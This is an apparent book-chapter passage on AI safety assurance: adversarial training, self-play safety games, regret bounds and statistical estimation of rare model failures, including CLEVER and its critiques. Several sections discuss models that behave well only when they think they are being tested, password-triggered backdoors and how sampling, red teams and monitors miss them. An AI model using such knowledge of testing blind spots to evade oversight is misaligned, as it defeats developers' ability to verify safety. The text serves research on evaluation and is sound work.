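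Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found that larger language models are not consistently more robust without adversarial training. With this training, larger models need fewer examples to learn to resist attacks. Attackers still gained more from extra computing power than defenders did for the models studied, although the trend suggested that defenders might eventually have the advantage with very large models.

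The board game Go is a stricter test because its rules are exact and a judge can determine every winner without error. Go programs play far better than any person, yet in 2022 researchers trained an attacker that regularly beat the strong program KataGo with moves that would fail against a competent amateur. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated adversarial training and a different network architecture. Each lost to a newly trained attacker, usually through a variation on the original weakness.

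This evidence favours Christiano on the direction of the trend and Yudkowsky on how much realistic budgets have achieved so far. It bears less on Christiano's second reply, because the defender in image classification and Go has to get every close case right, whereas a command screen with a wide margin could still work if it got most close cases wrong. Nobody has yet shown that a large model can learn such a margin and keep it against a strong attacker. The results of retesting language model defences are discouraging, since many of those defences were meant to stop plainly harmful requests.

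### Self-play and the guarantee at equilibrium

Training an attacker and a defender against each other is meant to make the search improve along with the model. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) describes a version in which one language model plays both roles. The attacker writes prompts, the defender answers them, and a reward model scores the result. The defender loses if it writes something harmful or refuses a harmless request. Because the defender keeps learning to block successful attacks, the attacker has to look for new ones, and it finds a wider variety than an attacker trained against a frozen model.

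Jaques claims that the defender will respond safely to every possible prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a simpler game where only harmful answers count, this is true if some defender strategy is safe on every prompt. The attacker's success rate at equilibrium must then be zero, because otherwise the defender could do better by switching to that strategy. It follows that no prompt can work, because the attacker could do better by switching to it.

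The argument is valid, but "the attacker could do better" refers to every possible prompt. An attacker that stops improving in training has only run out of improvements that its training method can find. To confirm that the game has reached equilibrium, the developer would need an attacker that always finds the best attack, which is the counterexample oracle in another form. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and although a perfect strategy exists for Go, KataGo still had a weakness that its self-play never exposed.

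The argument is more complicated if refusing a harmless request also counts as a loss. Suppose the defender can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one and answers both with probability q. It loses with probability q on the harmful request and 1 − q on the harmless one, so its best strategy against an attacker who may send either is q = ½. At this equilibrium it answers the harmful request half the time. The guarantee therefore requires a defender that can separate the two kinds of request perfectly, as well as a reward model that scores them correctly.

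In the reported experiments, self-play reduced harmful outputs by up to 95 per cent compared with models that had ordinary safety training, while refusals rose by only 5 per cent. Average performance on the benchmarks improved substantially, but the remaining harmful outputs are evidence that the game had not reached the equilibrium in the theorem, where there would be none.

Regret bounds show more exactly what a guarantee would cost. In the 1990s, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed that two players with small regret approach an equilibrium on average. Let both players use weighted voting for T rounds, with R<sub>A</sub> as the attacker's regret bound and R<sub>D</sub> as the defender's. If one of the defender's candidate models is safe on every prompt, the attacker's average success rate is at most R<sub>D</sub>/T. The attacker's own regret bound means that no fixed prompt would have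 done better than this average by more than R<sub>A</sub>/T. Therefore, if the developer picks one of the T versions of the defender at random, then for every prompt

$$P(\text{failure on this prompt})\le\frac{R_A+R_D}{T}.$$

With a million candidate models, 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts and a billion rounds, the right-hand side is about 0.00084. The number of prompts has little effect because the bound depends only on its logarithm. But to update its weights, the attacker has to know in every round how the current defender would respond to each of the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. If it learns only the result of the prompt it tried, the bandit bound applies, and the attacker needs more rounds than there are prompts before that bound guarantees anything.

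## What a search that finds nothing says about the failure rate

A search that finds nothing may show that failures are rare, depending on how its inputs were chosen, but it can't prove that no failure input exists.

### Random tests

In the simplest case, the developer draws n test inputs independently from a stated distribution and runs a frozen model on them. If the failure rate is p, the model passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e<sup>−pn</sup>. This is below 5 per cent whenever pn exceeds ln 20, which is about 3. A clean run of n tests therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate above about

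$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

One failure in the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

To show that the command screen errs on at most one command in a million, an auditor would have to check 3 million random commands and find no error. A screen with that failure rate could still make 1,000 errors in a deployment of 1 billion commands. To limit the expected number of errors to one, the auditor would need 3 billion tests without an error, three times the number of commands in the deployment.

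*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem. A self-driving car company considers one accident worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the car is worth releasing only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to be confident of that.

The rule also assumes that the developer didn't use the tests in training. If the developer retrains the screen on the commands it got wrong and then repeats the same tests, finding no failures proves little, because the screen may have learned only those commands.

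### Sampling in place of the oracle

Fresh random tests in each round solve the problem of repeated tests, and they can take the place of a counterexample oracle. In Angluin's version, the learner submits its i-th model to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)$$

new tests, where ε is the highest acceptable failure rate and δ is the acceptable risk of a wrong conclusion. The procedure is otherwise the same as with the oracle. A model with a failure rate above ε passes round i with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all the rounds, so the first model to pass has a failure rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

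With 2²⁰ candidate screens, one of them perfect, the halving algorithm needs at most 21 rounds. If ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first round takes about 3,700 tests, the 21st takes about 17,600, and all 21 together take about 223,000.

An oracle would have produced a screen that is right on every command, but the screen obtained from random tests may still err on one command in a thousand, or a million times in 10⁹ commands. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁶ would take 223 million tests. Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional tests, since reducing δ from 5 per cent to one in a million only doubles the number.

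### Adversarial tests and how to weight them

Suppose instead that a red team tries 10,000 difficult commands and the screen judges them all correctly. This doesn't show that ordinary commands fail less than three times in 10,000, because the red team's commands may be less likely to cause an error than random ones. For example, a team that spends its time on disguised deletions may never try the unusual file format that the screen misjudges. The tests also aren't independent, because a team that chooses each command based on the last result may produce 10,000 variations on one idea.

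The 3/n rule does support a claim about the search itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests treating a red team as a random process that generates inputs, and asking how often it would succeed. If n independent runs find nothing, the next run has at most about a 3/n chance of success. This bound is informative about attackers with the same methods and resources as the red team, but not about better ones.

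To draw a conclusion about deployment, the developer needs to know how much more often the search tries each input than deployment would produce it. Write p(x) for the probability of input x in deployment and q(x) for its probability in the search, and let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in deployment is

$$\sum_x p(x)F(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}F(x)\right].$$

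This identity is the basis of *importance sampling*. The developer draws tests from q, gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), and divides the sum of the weights by the number of tests. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure input that deployment can produce.

For example, suppose one command in 10,000 is a deletion, and the developer runs 10,000 tests, half of them deletions. The screen fails on 10 of the 5,000 deletions and on none of the other commands. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002/10,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Random sampling would need about five million commands to find one failure.

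If the tests find no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero whatever the weights are, but the true rate could be higher. Its upper limit depends on the largest weight. Here the ordinary commands have a weight of about 2, so 10,000 tests without a failure limit the overall failure rate only to 2 × 3/10,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁴. That is twice the limit from 10,000 random tests, although the developer has learned much more about deletions and somewhat less about everything else.

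The hard part is choosing a good q. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the probability f(x) that an agent would fail from a starting situation x. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so they trained the network on data from earlier, weaker versions of it. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), so they sampled situations in that proportion.

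The experiments used a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

| Episodes needed | Random tests | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| To find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, car | 11,000 | 750 |
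| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the testing needed to estimate how often failures occur by a factor of only 34. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to sample every common kind of failure adequately, while a search can stop at the first failure. A 34-fold reduction can still matter. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent by random testing, 36 never failed, so they couldn't rank those versions. With the weighted tests, they found a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

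Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against as many as 20 million random episodes. A developer who can't run such a check has no direct way to notice that the predictor has overlooked a kind of failure. If it has, most runs miss those failures and their estimates are too low, while an occasional run hits one with an enormous weight. Uesato and colleagues accept that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker versions, as with a backdoor that the earlier versions lacked.

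Importance sampling also works on a chatbot's replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that a given query produces a harmful reply. For some queries, such a reply appears only after 10,000 or more attempts. The method draws replies from a second, deliberately unsafe model and reweights them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts the remaining effort towards partly written replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

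### Forecasting from near misses

Repeated sampling can extract information even from tests the model passed. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous query on the first try might answer it once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

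Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants c and k. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit the two constants to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has a probability above 0.002, one in 100,000 above 0.017, and one in a million above 0.065. The developer would then expect some queries in a large deployment to elicit harmful replies fairly often, even if the test produced none.

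To test the method, the team had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as a test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For a specific harmful sentence, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test queries instead of the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72 per cent of the time.

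In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. A third experiment tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of how often this happened were off by about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the simpler method.

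These results are useful, but the method has only been tested on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for billions of queries, but they lacked the resources to check. A forecast fitted to ten queries also varies a good deal depending on which queries happen to be in the test set.

More seriously, the method needs near misses. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a password, queries without the password may all have elicitation probabilities close to zero, and the ten highest values then provide no evidence of what the password does. A model such as the command screen, which always gives the same answer to the same input, also has no near misses of this kind. The developer of such a model would have to look at its internal computation.

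### Estimating the rate without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, wants to estimate failure rates from that internal computation even when nobody can find an input that causes a failure. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are strong at the same time, and each is strong on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the failure rate is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No practical amount of sampling would reveal a rate that low, but the developer can calculate it by measuring how often each feature is strong on ordinary inputs.

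The Center is mainly interested in models that behave well only when they think they are being tested. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use. These mistakes might be far too rare for a red team to observe, but they would still give the model a higher failure rate than an honest one. Even a rough estimate of the failure rate could reveal the difference, because an honest model is very unlikely to produce something as complex as a catastrophic plan by accident.

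Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea at the Center on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would output a particular token next when given a random string of tokens from one of eight distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, then chose up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs, so few that random sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

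They compared four methods. Two use importance sampling and search for inputs that produce the token. One of these uses gradients to find input tokens that make the output token more likely, and samples them more often at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, with steps adapted from GCG, so it can find combinations of input tokens that jointly make the output token more likely.

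The other two methods don't need to find such an input. One fits a normal distribution to the margin between the target token and the winning token, then calculates how often the target token would win. The other splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the token.

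The typical errors below are converted from average squared errors. A factor of 5 means a typical estimate was five times too high or too low.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the margin | 11 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 5 |

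Searching for inputs therefore worked better than modelling the activations, but even the best method was off by a factor of about five. The table also overstates every method's accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer who didn't know the true probabilities couldn't make this adjustment, which was needed partly because many of the raw estimates were zero.

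Importance sampling fails when it is too hard to find inputs that produce the output in question. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be irreversible, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone can estimate the probability of that code as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. A method based on activations might also allow a new kind of training, in which the developer adjusts the model to lower the estimate directly. With importance sampling, this is ordinary adversarial training.

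Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the experiment without the adjustment. The importance-sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens. Recombined activations avoided the zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens, because the two parts of an activation aren't really independent.

Parulekar and Liu proposed a third approach, multilevel splitting. It starts with a population of artificial activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It discards the lower-scoring ones, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats until the survivors produce the token. If half survive each of 30 rounds, the estimated probability of the token is 2⁻³⁰, about 10⁻⁹.

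The splitting estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations and had lower squared error on a logarithmic scale on all three models, but they varied more from token to token. When the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily, recombined activations did better because they tended to overestimate. Overestimating is the better error for a safety case, but a method that only usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper limit.

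Parulekar and Liu say their method provides diagnostic evidence rather than a certificate. It assumes a particular distribution of activations, and the extreme activations it finds may not correspond to any real input. The smallest true probabilities are also uncertain, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in 2³² inputs. Nobody has shown that these results carry over from four-layer models to large chatbots, or from single tokens to long harmful replies.

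The independence assumption can also produce estimates that are far too low. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, computes it again in the next, and checks whether the answers agree. They always do, but a method that models one layer at a time doesn't track how the first answer depends on the input. It therefore treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates a probability of one half that they agree. If a harmful action required 40 such checks of different functions to pass, the method would estimate its probability at about 10⁻¹², even though the action was certain to happen.

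The Center considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason. It also accepts that accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are computationally infeasible. It hopes that a method could use the information that went into training the model, and that this would be enough to detect deliberate misbehaviour.

The theory is most advanced for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives methods for simple networks with random parameters and lists trained networks as an open problem. Another open problem is handling inputs that the developer can sample but whose distribution has no known formula. Both problems would have to be solved before a developer could apply the methods to a real command screen.

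### Kinds of failure that no test has shown

If random tests do find failures, the developer may want to know how many more kinds remain undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, partly answers this question. It estimates the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 10,000 random commands revealed 25 kinds of failure that occurred once each, the chance that the next command will reveal a new kind is about 25/10,000, or 0.25 per cent.

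To see why, suppose that kind j occurs on a random test with probability p<sub>j</sub>. The probability that test n + 1 shows a kind absent from the first n tests is the sum over all kinds of

$$p_j(1-p_j)^n.$$

The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in n + 1 tests is the sum of (n + 1)p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)ⁿ, which is n + 1 times the expected total probability of the kinds not seen in n tests. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of tests therefore estimates that probability correctly on average, apart from the negligible difference between n and n + 1.

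The estimate is most useful after repairs. If the developer fixes every kind of failure seen in the tests without creating new ones, the remaining failure rate is about 0.25 per cent, or 2.5 million errors in 10⁹ commands. Training on the examples may not fix every failure of the same kind, so the developer should confirm the figure with fresh tests. If another 10,000 random tests produced no failures, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate.

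The Good–Turing estimate depends on what counts as a kind of failure. If the developer treats every file format as a separate kind, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the unseen failures are. When no kind has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, and the developer has to use the 3/n rule instead. Applied to a red team's findings, Good–Turing would at best predict what the same red team will find next.

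### When deployment inputs differ from the tests

All these estimates of the failure rate in deployment assume that deployment inputs come from the distribution that the developer sampled or used to calculate the weights. If they don't, a developer who knows that no input is more than w times as common in deployment as in the tests can still bound the failure rate. If the rate on the test distribution is r, the rate in deployment is at most wr. With r = 10⁻⁶ and w = 100, it is at most 10⁻⁴, or 100,000 errors in 10⁹ commands.

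An attacker can make w enormous. A failure input that makes up one in 10¹² test commands hardly affects r, but someone who discovers it can send it all day. It may therefore be better to treat such inputs separately. If at most a fraction a of deployment inputs come from sources that the tests don't represent, and the bound above covers the others, the overall failure rate is at most

$$a+wr.$$

If *a* is one in 10,000, this is 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the example, even if every unrepresented command causes an error. The developer can reduce *a* by restricting who may submit commands or by sending unfamiliar commands to a person.

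Nobody can measure w for every possible input, but developers can measure changes in how often broad categories occur. If deletions rise from one command in 10,000 to one in 100, the estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ from the weighted tests becomes 2 × 10⁻⁵. This calculation assumes that the new deletions resemble the old ones, and an attacker would try to make them different.

Another response is to test on a wider distribution. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs or having other AI systems modify them. The widest distribution, uniform over all inputs, includes every failure input but gives each one a tiny probability. With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵⁰ would still leave 10⁴⁵⁰ failure inputs. The Center concedes that widening the distribution won't catch every deceptive model, since a model may anticipate a situation that the testers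 don't know about or can't reproduce.

After release, the developer can randomly sample live inputs. If an auditor checks 3,000 random commands from one day and finds no errors, that day's failure rate was at most about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This holds even if the commands have changed since the tests or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as long as the auditor judges the commands correctly. But the audit can't prevent the errors it finds, because the commands have already run.

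## Estimating the constants in a regret bound

A regret bound applies in advance, unlike an audit of live commands, but it is useful only if its constant is small enough. The developer therefore needs to estimate C in the bound C√T, and an estimate that is too low gives false confidence.

### How many decisions a guarantee takes

The bound limits the average excess loss per decision to C/√T. To get this below a target a, the learner has to make at least

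$$T\ge\left(\frac{C}{a}\right)^2$$

decisions. Because C is squared, a developer who underestimates it by a factor of ten will expect the guarantee after a hundredth of the decisions it really takes.

Suppose the company wants its command screen to make at most one more error per 10,000 commands than the best candidate, so a is 10⁻⁴. For weighted voting, C² is ½ ln N, which is 6.9 for a million candidates. The screen then needs about 7 × 10⁸ decisions, which takes eight days at 1,000 commands a second.

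If the comparison class contains every setting of a neural network with 10⁹ parameters of 16 bits each, N is 2 to the power of 16 billion. Then ln N is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, and the required run is about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ decisions, which takes more than 17 million years at the same rate. If one setting is perfect, the sharper bound of 4 ln N expected errors applies, and the average falls below 10⁻⁴ after 4.4 × 10¹⁴ decisions, or about 14,000 years.

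Real networks of this size learn useful tasks from far less data, so developers can learn almost nothing about them from these bounds, even though the bounds are correct. Nobody could run weighted voting over so many candidates, and developers use gradient descent instead. Its bound for convex losses, DG√T, has different constants.

### Which constants a developer can know

| Constant | Effect on the required run | How a developer can get it |
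|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates, N | Proportional to ln N | Compute it for a finite class |
| Distance to the comparator, D | Proportional to D² | Choose a limit and assume a good model lies within it |
| Largest gradient, G | Proportional to G² | Compute a limit for simple models; search for it in large ones |
| Largest single loss | Proportional to its square | Compute it for right-or-wrong labels; assume it for real-world harm |
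| Latency, k | Proportional to k, with k learners in rotation | Measure it, where errors come to light |

Counting the settings of a network is easy, but many of them behave almost identically. A covering number counts only as many models as it takes to have one within a small distance δ of every setting, on every input. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) bounds the logarithm of this number for a layered network by an expression of the form

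$$r\,\log\!\left(3+\frac{B\Lambda}{\delta}\right),$$

where r is the number of parameters, B is the largest size a parameter may have, and Λ combines the *Lipschitz constants* of the layers. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Underestimating Λ tenfold makes this expression too small by at most 2.3 per parameter, while simply counting 16-bit settings gives 11.1 per parameter. The covering number therefore improves on the count only if BΛ/δ is below about 65,000.

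If a chatbot gets a rating only for the reply it wrote, its regret bound also depends on K, the number of possible replies it might have to try. The standard bound for choosing among N models with this feedback is proportional to √(KT ln N). For replies of 100 tokens, K can be 10⁵⁰⁰, which makes the bound useless. Christiano argues that exploration is much easier if the system receives a demonstration of a good reply in each round. This is an assumption about the task, but a developer can test it by checking whether training works.

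The distance D is harder to estimate because it is measured from the starting parameters to a good model that nobody has found yet. If each of 10⁹ parameters may move by up to 1, D can be as large as 31,600. With a largest gradient of 1 and a target of 10⁻⁴, the run must then last 10¹⁷ decisions. If a good model lies within a distance of 10, 10¹⁰ decisions are enough. The developer may choose 10 as the limit, but must then justify the claim that a good model exists that close to the start.

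The largest single loss for the command screen is 1 because the loss counts errors, but it is much larger if the loss is the damage a command does. If the worst command does a thousand times the damage of a typical bad one, the run has to be a million times as long to reach the same target, with loss measured in units of typical damage. The developer can't learn the worst case from past incidents if it has never happened. UK AISI lists as an open question how far theory can bound the largest harm from a system's mistakes, given assumptions about an adversary's power. Until someone answers it, the developer has to assume a limit or build one in, for example by keeping backups that the agent can't reach.

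Latency is the easiest to measure, since the company can log when each verdict changed the model. If k learners take turns to handle a latency of k decisions, each makes T/k decisions, so their total regret is at most k times C√(T/k), or C√(kT). A latency of 1,000 raises the required run from 7 × 10⁸ to 7 × 10¹¹ decisions. But the log covers only errors that the auditor finds. A flaw found after a year has a latency of a year's decisions, and the model can't learn from a flaw that is never found.

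### Searching for the largest gradient

G is the length of the largest gradient over all inputs. For some models, it can be bounded with a formula. In a linear yes-or-no classifier with the usual logistic loss, the gradient is never longer than the input vector, so a limit on the length of inputs also limits G. For a deep network, the developer can measure the gradient on many inputs and keep the largest value. This is an adversarial search that uses gradient length in place of the failure score, and like a search for failures, it may miss the worst input.

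If the search misses that input, the estimate of G is too low and the bound looks tighter than it is. Suppose the largest gradient across a million test commands is 2, but one rare kind of command gives 20. The developer will expect the guarantee to hold after a hundredth of the decisions it actually requires. So a developer who turns to regret bounds because adversarial search is incomplete still needs adversarial search to establish the bound.

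A bound on past regret avoids this problem. In the proof for gradient descent, each round adds a term proportional to the squared length of that round's gradient. Once the run is over, the developer can add up the squared lengths of the gradients that occurred instead of assuming that each gradient was as long as G. But this bound doesn't limit future gradients, and a safety case written before release has to limit them.

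Clipping gradients doesn't solve the problem either. Many developers shorten any gradient that exceeds a chosen limit, which keeps each update small. The proof then gives a bound in terms of the shortened gradients, but the guarantee can fail on inputs where the gradient was clipped, because the loss there can exceed what the shortened gradient implies.

### The CLEVER score

Most research on such maxima concerns how sensitive a network's output is to its inputs rather than to its parameters. The two sensitivities are closely related. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) explains that a change to an early layer's parameters changes the input to the later layers, so its effect on the output depends on how much those layers magnify changes.

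Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to estimate one of these maxima by sampling. Suppose an image classifier prefers the label "cat" to "dog" by a margin g(x₀) on a photograph x₀. Let L be the largest gradient of this margin within a distance R of the photograph. The margin can't shrink by more than L per unit of distance, so no change shorter than

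$$\min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\,R\right)$$

can turn the cat into a dog. The formula is a theorem, but L is unknown.

Their method, CLEVER, computes the gradient at random points near the photograph, in 500 batches of 1,024 points, and records the largest value in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the 500 maxima and takes that limit as the estimate of L. Extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues later used to forecast rare outputs, justifies this approach. The estimate can exceed the largest gradient in the sample, which is an improvement on taking the maximum.

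The team compared the scores with the smallest changes that two strong attacks needed to fool the classifiers. A correct score can't be larger than the change in a successful attack. For two large image classifiers, the score was smaller in more than 96 per cent of the tests. In the rest, the attack succeeded at or within the supposedly safe distance. For one small network and the easiest wrong label, the average score was 0.014, but one attack needed an average change of only 0.013, so the score was too high for at least some images. The fitted distribution passed a statistical test for nearly all images, but that test only compares it with the sampled gradients, so it can't detect a steep region that the sample missed.

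Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each input to one of a fixed number of levels before an ordinary, fragile network processes it. The output then changes in steps, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at their edges. Random points almost never fall on an edge, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and gives it an excellent score, although the network is as fragile as before.

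CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a perfect staircase doesn't have, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the input is a single number and the ramps cover one billionth of its range, the chance that any of the 512,000 sampled points lands on a ramp is only about 1 in 2,000. The estimate is then almost certainly zero, while the true constant can be a billion times that of the original network.

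Goodfellow also pointed out that rounding inside a computer can create such steps by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. A user who gets a good score therefore can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that the score is a tool for developers who can see how their network processes an input. Such a developer can compute gradients as if the rounding step left the input unchanged. The paper tested this on a 121-layer image classifier. Coarser colours lowered the average score for the easiest wrong label from 0.142 to 0.102, and image compression lowered it to 0.115. Neither made the network look more robust, whereas rounding without this correction would have.

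The reply works for a staircase that the developer installed, and Goodfellow had already accepted that users who know about such a problem may be able to correct it. But the reply doesn't turn the estimate into a bound, and it doesn't help with a steep region that training created. A network with a backdoor may be flat around every ordinary input and very steep near the trigger, and the developer has no known rounding step to remove.

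Sampled maxima are practical, so researchers still use them for language models. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) correctly describes them as lower bounds on the true constant and argues that they are often more useful than the available upper bounds. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the sensitivity of models near a starting point on samples of 100 or 1,000 pairs of inputs and labels the largest values an upper bound, although a sampled maximum cannot exceed the true one. The wrong label matters little for comparing models, but anyone who used the number in a safety case would make the error Goodfellow described.

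### Limits that are certain but enormous

A method for computing Lipschitz constants exactly would make the search unnecessary, but *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that this is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. An approximation with a known error limit would be enough for a safety case. However, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves, under a standard hypothesis about hard computations, that no efficient method can guarantee an estimate even to within a factor that grows almost as fast as the number of inputs.

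*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains why it is hard to estimate a three-layer network's Lipschitz constant to within any guaranteed factor. A network might output zero on every input except perhaps a few hidden ones. Its Lipschitz constant is zero if there are no such inputs and positive otherwise. Even an estimate guaranteed only to within a factor of a million must be zero in the first case and positive in the second. Producing it therefore requires determining whether a hidden input exists, which is the same question a developer would ask a counterexample oracle.

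The difficulty remains even for simpler networks. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer whose output is a convex function of the input. Convexity makes it easy to find the input with the lowest output, but deciding whether the Lipschitz constant reaches a given value is still NP-complete. As with verification, the problem may be easier for a particular network.

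A developer can always get a reliable upper limit by multiplying the constants of the layers. The constant of a single component may be known exactly. For example, *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, multiplies changes by at most ½. Measurements on the attention scores of two language models reached 0.4995 and 0.4999. But the product of the layers' constants is accurate only if every layer reaches its maximum on the same input and in the same direction.

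The product can be very large. When Newhouse and colleagues trained a language model with 145 million parameters to predict 39.4 per cent of tokens correctly, matching their unconstrained baseline, the upper limit on its Lipschitz constant was 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so it operated far from the worst case on ordinary text. But the batch is only a sample, and other inputs could produce larger activations. If sampling gave an estimate of 10 for the constant and the product gave 10²⁶⁴, and the limits on G were equally far apart, the developer would know the required length of the run only to within a factor of 10⁵²⁶.

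An upper limit that is too high is safer than a sampled maximum because it still gives a true bound, though one with little or no practical value. A sampled maximum gives a bound that looks useful but may be false.

Developers can also keep the constant small during training instead of estimating it afterwards. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to about 45 per cent accuracy, with upper limits on the constant of 15.2 and 7,619. The classifier with the lower limit stayed more accurate under attack. The restriction reduces accuracy more in language models. One with 145 million parameters and a limit of 10 predicted only 21 per cent of tokens correctly. Developers would need a better trade-off between accuracy and a low limit before they could base a large chatbot's safety case on an enforced limit.

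### Whether neural networks have low regret at all

Even exact values of D and G wouldn't give a regret bound for a neural network, because the theorem for gradient descent requires convex losses. Christiano still expects networks to behave as if they had such a bound. In the 2018 exchange, he said that when the distribution of inputs changes, developers can retrain on the new inputs until the errors stop. He added that all the evidence he knew of fitted this.

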